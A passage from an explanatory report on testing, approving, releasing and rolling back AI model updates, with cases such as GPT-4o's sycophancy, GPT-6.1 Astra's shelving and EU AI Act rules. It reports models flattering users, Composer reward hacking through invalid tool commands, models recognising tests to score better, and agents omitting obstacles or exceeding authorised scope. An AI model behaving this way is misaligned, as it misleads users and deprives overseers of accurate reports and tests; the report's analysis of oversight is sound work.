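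Going back to the old model to solve one problem can cause others, as the last row shows. Returning to Llama 3 would have restored some correct grades but lost over half of those that Llama 3.1 got right. In the pharmacy example, returning to release 14 would repair 50 answers and break 70. That could still be the right decision if the 50 errors it repairs are dangerous and the 70 it introduces are trivial, but the supplier should check both lists first.

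Many safety tests use a language model to judge the answers, so updating the judge can change a safety score even if the tested chatbot hasn't changed. The supplier should either use the same judge for both releases or have the new judge regrade the old release's answers.

Newer judges also made errors that a more capable model might be expected to avoid. In 18.3% of the correct grades that newer Gemini Flash models lost under EXAM, the model reasoned soundly but gave a final grade that contradicted its reasoning. The exact share is uncertain because Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted the errors into categories, and the researchers manually checked only 50 of nearly 12,000.

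### Setting a limit on how much worse

A supplier usually needs to show only that an update has made nothing important much worse, not that the update is better. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test for the same task when they compare a cheaper drug with an established one. They set the largest loss they would accept, called the margin, before they see any results. The new treatment passes only if the data rule out a larger loss.

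For *n* questions with *b* negative and *c* positive flips, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(c-b)^2/n}}{n}$$

With 50 negative and 70 positive flips among 1,000 questions, the interval runs from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of about 4.1. If the supplier had set a margin of one point, release 15 would pass, even though McNemar's test did not show that it was better.

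Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence. Suppose the supplier tests only 100 questions and finds five negative flips and three positive ones. McNemar's statistic is 0.5, far from significant, but the interval runs from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of 3.5, so the test was too small to rule out a serious loss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (published safety report) for an August update, calls versions comparable when their results don't differ significantly. That is reassuring only if the tests were large enough to detect a loss that matters.

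A small margin requires a large test. If the two releases are equally accurate and 12% of answers change between right and wrong, the supplier needs about 9,400 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of one percentage point. The supplier should write the margin down before the test, because it might be tempted to widen it after a disappointing result. It also needs separate margins for medical accuracy, refusals and anything else it considers essential, so that a gain in politeness can't offset a loss in safety.

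The supplier should also compare each release with the version that had the full safety assessment, not only with the previous one. Five updates that each lose 0.8 points would all be within a one-point margin, but together they would lose four points.

All these comparisons require the same test under the same conditions. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, its set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier test. It had also changed some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so it rightly tested GPT-6 Astra again on the new ones. A supplier that instead copies the old version's score from an earlier report may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

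### Failures too rare to see

A test of 1,000 questions can show whether a chatbot often makes mistakes, but not whether it tells one customer in 10,000 to take a fatal dose. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

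After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the supplier needs about 47,000 tests in total to show the same thing.

Comparing two versions takes even more tests. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the supplier would need about 235,000 tests of each release. It can't simply reuse its old results for rare failures, though it will be tempted to. If it ran 30,000 tests on release 14 and 3,000 on release 15, adding them together would assume that the two releases fail equally often, which is what it is trying to find out. The 3,000 tests of release 15 alone only bound its failure rate at 1 in 1,000.

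The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the supplier reaches 30,000 tests by writing 300 versions of each of 100 questions, and the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike. The supplier has in effect run only 100 tests, so the bound is 3%.

Testers can detect a change with fewer prompts if they use ones that make failure more likely, such as jailbreaks. If jailbreaks succeed 5% of the time on release 14 and 10% of the time on release 15, about 430 prompts for each release give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result doesn't measure how often ordinary customers will get dangerous advice, but such an increase is a good reason for the supplier to investigate before release.

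The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from a shorter test set's good record. Suppose the full set found faults in 20 earlier updates, and the shorter set would have caught all 20. If the next update is like the earlier ones, the shorter set could still miss up to about 14% of such faults.

### Tests that don't resemble real use

The formulas apply only to the kind of question in the test. Suppose questions about drug interactions make up 1% of the pharmacy's test set but 20% of what customers ask. Release 14 gets 2% of all questions wrong. Release 15 gets only 1% of ordinary questions wrong, but 10% of those about interactions:

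| | Error rate on the test set | Error rate for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Release 14 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Release 15 | 1.1% | 2.8% |

Release 15 makes about half as many errors as release 14 in the test, but 40% more in use. Adding test questions of the same kinds in the same proportions would only make the supplier more confident in the wrong conclusion that release 15 is more accurate in use.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying earlier conversations with a new model, after protecting the users' privacy. *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), a news digest from AI Brief, reports OpenAI's claim that this improved its estimates of how often models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave after release. For agent tasks, OpenAI simulates tool use so that the tests don't affect live systems.

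Replaying recorded conversations through a new model is a sensible test, but the user's later messages in each one respond to the old model's answers. If the new model leaves out a warning, a real customer might ask a follow-up question that appears in no recorded conversation. People may also start using the new model for tasks they never gave the old one.

A further difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it does in use. AI Brief reports that replayed conversations make this less likely. The effect can distort a comparison between versions if one of them recognises tests more often. Suppose neither version misbehaves when it recognises a test, and neither mistakes real use for one:

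| | Misbehaves in real use | Recognises tests | Misbehaves in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2% | 20% of the time | 1.6% |
| New version | 3% | 60% of the time | 1.2% |

The new version is worse but scores better, and a larger test would not correct the error.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume that future versions will always recognise tests. Two versions are too few to support such a firm prediction, but the finding makes a small improvement in GPT-6.2 Astra's safety scores hard to interpret, since it could mean better behaviour or better recognition of the test.

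### GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced measured regressions in two models in autumn 2026 and released only one of them.

GPT-6 Luna is the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the version of 7 October, covers tests of health advice, factual errors and resistance to jailbreaks, among others. On 29 October OpenAI replaced that version with one meant to give shorter and less flattering answers. It had reason to care about flattery, having withdrawn an update of GPT-4o for that fault in 2025. Infobae (2026) reports the following scores from the tables in OpenAI's addendum to the card:

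| Test (maximum 100) | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, which the addendum presents only in a chart.

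The decline on the mental health test is probably real. OpenAI reports a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar and the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points. The 3.05-point decline would be about 2.2 times that, just beyond the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Shorter answers don't obviously explain the lower scores. Answers in the health tests were 12% shorter on average, but the main HealthBench score already adjusts for length.

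Whether these losses were acceptable depends partly on which earlier model the new version is compared with. It still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. On this measure, the update therefore left people better off than they had been in the summer, but worse off than they had been since 7 October. It reached people who had not logged in and those on the free and cheapest paid plans. Subscribers to the more expensive plans got it only after using up their allowance of the main model.

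The benefit is harder to judge than the losses. OpenAI published measurements of what got worse, but its announcement included no comparative results for flattery, according to the AI website Mixed, which Infobae cites. Less flattery could well be worth a small loss of accuracy, particularly for someone who wants approval for a bad medical decision. But Infobae mentions no limit on the losses that OpenAI had set beforehand.

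OpenAI treated the updated model as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and used the same safeguards as for the 7 October version. Developers can reasonably assume High capability instead of proving that a small update left a model below the threshold. But this assumption doesn't prove that the old safeguards work equally well with the new model, which might, for instance, be easier to talk out of a refusal.

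A month earlier, OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after regressions in honesty and in staying within authorised scope (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). A model that exceeds its authorised scope, the limits on what it may do for its user, could delete files or enter someone else's system before anyone can object if it is working as an agent. By contrast, a reader can check a wrong answer before acting on it, although someone on a free plan who asks about medicine often won't.

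The regression in honesty makes the problem worse, because people supervise agents partly by reading the agents' reports on their work. If those reports become less reliable, the developer loses one way of noticing that an agent has gone too far. Withholding the model was therefore the better justified of the two decisions. It also disrupted users less than a withdrawal would have, since nobody outside OpenAI depended on the new version yet.

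After this decision, a loss of honesty still did not always stop a release. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol although both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. OpenAI had also found that they resisted jailbreaks less well, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Thezvi describes this adjustment as a partial fix.

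## Approving, releasing and reversing a change

OpenAI's tests showed what had got worse in GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Astra, but its staff still had to decide what to do about it. Change control is the procedure for such decisions, covering who may approve a change, how fast it reaches users and how to reverse it.

### From proposal to approval

After complaints that the pharmacy's chatbot gives answers that are too long, an engineer proposes the 50-word limit for release 15. The proposal should state the exact change, the reason for it and a measure of success, such as cutting the average answer from 120 words to 50. Without that measure, the supplier might keep a change that carries some risk and achieves nothing.

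The next step is the impact assessment. Before testing, someone works out which answers the change could affect and what the worst outcome would be, so that the supplier knows what to test. Here, the change could affect every answer, and the worst outcome would be the loss of the advice to see a pharmacist.

The supplier then sorts the change into a class, which determines how much checking it gets:

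| Class | Example | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | New opening hours in a reference document | Automatic tests and a team leader's approval |
| Major | The 50-word limit, a new adapter, a new model | Full tests of medical advice and refusals, the chief pharmacist's approval, staged release |
| Emergency | Blocking answers about one drug after a report of dangerous advice | A quick check, one approver on call, full review within days |

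The class of a change should depend on what the change could affect, not on the size of the edit. A one-sentence edit to a prompt looks routine, and an engineer with a deadline has an incentive to classify it that way, so someone else should confirm the class.

The supplier also sets its acceptance limits before the tests. Besides the one-point margin for medical accuracy, it might require the changed model to refer users to a pharmacist on every question where release 14 does.

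The chief pharmacist decides whether to approve the change, because an engineer who forgot about drug interactions when writing the sentence will probably forget them again when judging the results. She needs to see the failed answers as well as the averages, and she must be free to refuse. Suppose she finds that several answers have lost their warnings about blood pressure medicine. She sends the change back, and the engineer adds an instruction to the prompt that the chatbot must never leave out a safety warning. The new prompt is a different configuration, so it becomes release 16 and goes through the tests again. Her approval covers only the files listed in the version record for that release.

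### When developers reassess dangerous abilities

The largest developers also have to classify changes, because they can't repeat a full assessment of dangerous abilities after every one. Their safety frameworks define which changes call for a new assessment.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers every frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that the company plans to release. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the earlier reports on abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Smaller updates are covered if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 requires an assessment when a new frontier model is first released, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. Anthropic's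 older policy required an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic rewrote the policy around published risk reports in February 2026.

An update might add no abilities but make the model refuse half as often. OpenAI's wording fits this case best because the old safeguards report would no longer apply, but someone would first have to notice that the model refuses less. Google DeepMind's trigger depends on gains in ability or performance, so it would probably not apply. Neither would Anthropic's old compute threshold. A periodic risk report could cover the updated model, but perhaps only months after people began using it.

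Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require frontier companies to assess a new model earlier, whenever they begin to train it or use it internally. Internal use matters because a new model may help to build its successor and could pass on a fault through the code or training data it produces.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, also described a step Anthropic would take voluntarily. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on upcoming models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and uses the gains to improve itself further. The Straits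 Times' article of the same title adds that Amodei may lengthen the wait and recommends a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as this work and what counts as capabilities research. That is a serious weakness, because a better method for training a model to follow instructions could count as either. The exemption itself is sensible, though, because it lets safety researchers use the model first, which amounts to a staged release inside the company.

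Two weeks is also short, and people will find faults in that time only if they look for them. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the rule delays only the extra help the new one would give. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### Releasing in stages

After approval, the supplier gives release 16 to a small share of customers and widens access in steps. Suppose the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a day, and release 16 has a fault that produces dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. If conversations are independent, the chance that the fault occurs at least once in *n* conversations is

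$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

for *n* = 10,000. But a customer who gets bad advice usually doesn't know that it is bad. If one affected customer in 20 reports it, the supplier hears of the fault at a rate of only one in 200,000 conversations:

| Stage | Conversations so far | Chance that the fault has occurred | Chance that someone has reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of customers for two days | 2,000 | 18% | 1% |
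| 20% for two days | 10,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 50% for three days | 40,000 | 98% | 18% |
| Everyone for a week | 180,000 | Almost 100% | 59% |

By the end of the last stage, about 18 customers will have received dangerous advice, and there is still a 41% chance that the supplier does not know. Even a report may not help if the person who reads it assumes it is a misunderstanding.

Staged release works much better for common faults. A fault that occurs in one of every 100 conversations would affect about 20 customers in the first two days, and the supplier would have a 63% chance of hearing about it. If every customer received the release at once, the fault would affect about 400 of them in the same time.

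The supplier is more likely to find the fault if it searches for it instead of waiting for complaints. A program could flag every answer that discusses two drugs without mentioning a pharmacist. If it caught 80% of the dangerous answers, the chance of finding the fault within 10,000 conversations would rise from 5% to 55%. Such a program finds only faults that someone has thought of, which is a good reason to have the pharmacist read a random sample of conversations too.

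During these stages the supplier should choose at random which customers get release 16 and keep the others on release 14. Otherwise it could not tell whether a rise in complaints came from the new release or from the start of the flu season. The supplier should also write down beforehand what will stop the release, for example two confirmed cases of a missing warning, and name someone who can stop it at night or at the weekend. If nothing goes wrong, release 16 becomes the standard version and the supplier keeps release 14 ready to load.

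Some harms develop too slowly for any of these measures to catch. A chatbot that gradually persuades people to manage an illness without a doctor would look fine after two days, and its users might rate it highly.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

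OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

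For example, if flattery becomes a problem at 5 points on some scale and three changes add 2 points each, every change passes when tested alone but the combination fails. OpenAI did test the combined model before launch, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model harms people asking in good faith.

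The general tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

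The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do well on it. The experts' impressions were vague, but OpenAI should have given them more weight because they came from a different source. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

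The reversal took several days:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday and Sunday | Monitored early use, and by Sunday saw that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

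OpenAI carried out the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The prompt change was useful in the meantime because it reached users sooner and didn't require replacing the model.

After the April update, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, block a launch even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It was adding tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected people to notice little difference, but it promised to announce even subtle changes in future, along with their known limitations.

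OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with that promise. Its later release of GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to reconcile with it, because that model's reports were less candid. A promise that a problem can block a launch doesn't specify how bad the problem has to be, so OpenAI still needs acceptance limits.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes only later answers. Someone who stopped taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice is still not taking it, and may never use the chatbot again. The supplier therefore needs to know which customers received the faulty release so that it can contact them. If it doesn't store conversations, for privacy reasons, it may have to issue a public warning instead.

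The effects of a bad change are harder to undo when the model is an agent that acts on its own. Restoring the agent's earlier weights doesn't bring back a file it deleted or recall an email it sent. Developers should therefore limit what a changed agent can do in the first stages of its release, for instance by having it move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them.

After a rollback, the restored model may also receive text that the faulty version produced. If a customer continues an earlier conversation, the bad advice is part of the model's input, and the model may build on it. Saved memories cause the same problem, because restoring the old weights doesn't remove anything stored while the faulty version was running. OpenAI found that memory could make GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases. Faulty answers can also end up in the next set of training conversations, or on public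 web pages where a later version may find them, as happened with Grok.

A rollback works only if the old configuration still runs. The provider may have retired the old model, or another program may now depend on the new version's format. A supplier can find such problems by rehearsing the rollback before the release.

### Urgent repairs

Suppose the fault is more common, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 1,000, or to 20 customers a day. If the normal procedure takes a week, another 140 customers will receive dangerous advice while the supplier checks that the repair is safe. If the supplier has no official fast route, staff will probably create an unofficial one, in which whoever is available edits the live prompt without recording the change.

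The fast route can be safer if it allows only certain changes. These include restoring a configuration that has already passed its tests and adding restrictions that are easy to inspect and remove, such as switching off a feature or sending all questions about drug interactions to a pharmacist. The fast route should not allow new weights, because further training or a direct edit can cause faults that no quick check would find.

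Even an emergency change needs a second person, such as an on-call pharmacist, to check that the dangerous answer has stopped and that the chatbot still refuses a short list of harmful requests. The change should also expire after, say, three days unless the normal procedure has approved it. Otherwise a sentence added to the prompt in a hurry can stay there for years, even after everyone has forgotten what it was for. OpenAI changed its prompt on that Sunday night and had completely returned to the earlier model within about two days.

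The later review should look at both the repair and the procedure. The reviewer should add the failed question to the test set, ask why the fault got through, and count how often staff use the fast route. If half of all changes are emergencies, staff are probably using that route to avoid the tests.

### Approving planned changes in advance

Medical regulators also speed up changes by reviewing them in advance. In the United States, the maker of a medical device that contains AI may have to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a new application before it changes the software. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can instead describe planned changes in its original application. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying each time.

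The plan has three parts. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the modification protocol includes acceptance criteria defined in advance. The example in the last column is invented and concerns software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and the performance they should affect | Retraining on images from new makes of scanner |
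| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change | The software must find 95% of cases in 2,000 images from hospitals that supplied no training data, and 95% in each age group |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks | Fewer missed cases on the new scanners, but possibly more false alarms in children, whose results the manufacturer checks separately |

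According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer must carry out the changes exactly as the plan prescribes. If the retrained software found only 93% of cases, the manufacturer could not install it under the plan. The manufacturer would need a new application to make the software look for tumours too, because that change is outside the plan. Ballard Spahr adds that the impact assessment must consider the changes both individually and together.

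A pharmacy chatbot has a narrow purpose, so its supplier can list the changes it expects to make, such as monthly corrections to drug information, and have the chief pharmacist approve their tests and limits just once. The supplier could then quickly release each correction that passes.

A general-purpose model is harder to assess. The maker of the X-ray software knows what hospitals will use it for and can test it on images from the patients they treat. People use one language model to draft contracts, teach children and run computer systems, and its developer learns of some uses only after they cause trouble. An impact assessment can't cover those uses in advance, and a group of test users can't represent everyone who uses the model.

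The developer can instead list what must stay the same however people use the model, such as refusals of dangerous requests, honest reports by agents and scores below a set level on tests of weapons knowledge. The plan would permit certain types of change as long as the results stay within those limits. It gives a weaker assurance than the FDA's plan because it covers only what the developer thought to measure. GPT-4o could have passed under such a plan, since OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

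The rule about combined effects could apply to AI models almost unchanged. It would have required OpenAI to consider what its separate training changes might do together, though OpenAI could still have reached the wrong answer. Outside review is harder to copy, because the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan, while a developer that writes a similar plan for its own use also decides whether the limits are strict enough.

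### Models that learn from their users

In the cases so far, the supplier has had time to test one version before the next replaced it. Cursor, which makes a programming editor with built-in AI, has shortened that time to a few hours. Its Tab model suggests code as a programmer types. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Tab receives over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trained it by treating each accepted or rejected suggestion as a reward signal.

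In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model for longer programming tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Each round begins with billions of tokens from users' work with the current version. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards and uses them to calculate an adjustment to all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if there is no significant regression. The round takes about five hours. This speed helps the training because the reactions concern the same version that Cursor is adjusting, or nearly the same one.

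In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but they were measured during real work, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

Composer also learned to collect rewards without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer therefore learned to avoid penalties by giving invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by counting those commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking more questions before making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. When monitoring showed that it was editing less and less, Cursor changed the reward again.

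Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulated training, because users want their work done and react badly when it isn't. That is plausible for code, which often fails visibly, but much less convincing for a chatbot that gives personal advice, because GPT-4o's users seemed to like the version that flattered them. The post also leaves out whether Cursor's tests check that each new version still refuses harmful requests.

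At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 in a week. If each version lost 0.05 percentage points of accuracy on some task, the model would lose 1.7 points in that week, yet every version would pass an ordinary test. The developer would need over 300,000 questions to rule out a loss as small as 0.05 points, even if only 1% of answers changed between right and wrong from one version to the next. Frequent releases also make staged release less effective. If a fault takes a day to recognise, four later versions will already exist, all trained from the faulty one and probably with the same fault. The developer can reverse the damage only if it has kept the earlier versions and can find out which one introduced the fault.

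The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the safety risk with an imaginary programming assistant that learns continuously from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so it learns to give in. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. After six months, the original safety report no longer describes the model accurately.

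These are scenarios without measurements, and the essay concedes that large-scale continual learning had not reached frontier models by January 2026. Composer doesn't quite fit them, because Cursor trains it from live use but still produces separate versions and tests each one before release. The essay argues that constant learning leaves no natural boundary between versions. However, a developer can create one by training a copy and releasing it only after it passes testing.

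The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative discusses several responses, none of them fully developed. Developers could log what a model learned from its users, or keep the parts responsible for safety separate from those that learn. Researchers could check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still present after each update, although current methods for finding them assume the model doesn't change. Regulators could limit how far a model may drift before someone must reassess it, though this would protect people from common faults much better than from rare ones.

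If a developer tests a model constantly and the tests feed into training, the model may learn to pass them without becoming safer. The developer therefore has to keep test conversations out of the training data and replace the questions regularly.

When a model is updated as often as Cursor's, nobody can properly review the failed answers of every version. The alternative is to approve the update process once, as the FDA does with a manufacturer's plan. The approver examines the sources of training data, the reward, the automatic tests and the conditions that stop a release, and the software then applies them to every version. But the manufacturer's plan describes specific modifications, whereas nobody can specify what a model will learn from millions of users next week. Any version can also be released with a fault that the approved tests don't detect.

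A developer could combine the two by letting the approved process release small updates, comparing each with the last fully assessed version. People would assess one version in full every week, for example, and the service would return to the previous fully assessed version if that version failed. Any change to the process would need its own approval, including a change to the reward, even one that closes a loophole as Cursor's did. This is because a new reward gives the model something different to exploit and affects every version trained afterwards.

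## Legal duties when a model is modified

Developers mostly decide for themselves which changes need a new assessment, but some laws now limit that choice. The EU's AI Act has one test for changes to AI systems used for risky purposes, such as ranking job applicants, and another for changes to general-purpose models such as Llama, whatever people build with them.

| | High-risk AI system | General-purpose AI model |
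|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Is the change a substantial modification? | Does the change make a downstream modifier the provider of a model? |
| Main test | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose | A significant change to the model, which the European Commission measures mainly by training compute |
| Main consequence | A new conformity assessment | Duties to document the modification, and further duties for the most advanced models |
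| Date of application | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025 |

The pharmacy's supplier could face both tests, because it fine-tuned Llama and also sells the finished chatbot.

### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose in an area such as employment, education or law enforcement. The high-risk category also includes AI systems that are certain regulated products an outside body must check, such as some medical devices, or that are safety components of those products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

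A substantial modification is a later change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the legal requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. If a customer made the change, the customer becomes the provider.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a European think tank on regulation, works through several cases. In one, a retailer buys a system that screens applicants for entry-level shop jobs:

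| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The system also rates existing staff for promotion, using new company data and video analysis | Probably, if the first assessment did not anticipate it |
| It screens applicants for every job in the company | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Unclear, since accuracy may shift between groups of applicants |
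| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Unclear, although the risk may change without any new code or data |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

The last three are routine changes, so the uncertainty matters in practice. CERRE recommends that official guidelines list the kinds of change that could affect compliance, including fine-tuning, unlearning, revised system prompts and altered safety filters. If the pharmacy's chatbot were a high-risk system, limiting its answers to 50 words could be a substantial modification, because the limit might make the medical advice less accurate.

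A provider can avoid some later assessments by including planned changes in the first one, much as the FDA allows for medical devices. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad plan saves work later, but the provider must show that the system will still comply after any of the planned changes.

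Even a properly planned change to one product can cause problems in another. In CERRE's hospital example, one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the alarm threshold on the ward. The first vendor retrains its program under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward program then receives risk estimates that differ from those its vendor tested it with, so its alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed it. Each vendor could have followed the rules, and it is unclear who would have to test the two programs together.

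A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without making any technical change. If the pharmacy started using its chatbot to rank job applicants, the new purpose would be enough to make it a provider. It is harder to say whether the same applies when an employee only asks a general chatbot to summarise applications. CERRE warns that a low threshold here would turn many ordinary users into providers.

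When someone else becomes the provider, the original provider must supply the information and technical access needed for the new assessment, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Later dates, and an exception for older systems

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems with a purpose listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. It also lets authorities fine an original provider that fails to cooperate with a new provider.

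A system that was on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its provider makes "significant changes" to its design. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

This exception gives companies a reason to release systems before the deadline and then leave the design unchanged. A vendor might put off a useful safety improvement because it would bring the whole system under the new rules. The law uses "significant changes" here and "substantial modification" elsewhere, and doesn't make clear whether a change could be one without being the other.

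### When a modifier becomes the provider of a model

The original provider of a general-purpose model still has duties after release. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. Fine-tuning or quantizing it doesn't create a new model with new duties, but the provider has to keep the documentation up to date. If the model has "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's category for the most advanced models, the provider also has to keep assessing and reducing that risk.

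A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Since this is hard to measure, the European Commission adds an indicative criterion, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot be expected to know that figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies:

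| What the modifier knows | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that amount |
| Not enough, and the model has systemic risk | One third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Not enough, and the model does not have systemic risk | One third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

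The fixed figures come from the compute levels at which the law presumes systemic risk (10<sup>25</sup>) and the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose (10<sup>23</sup>).

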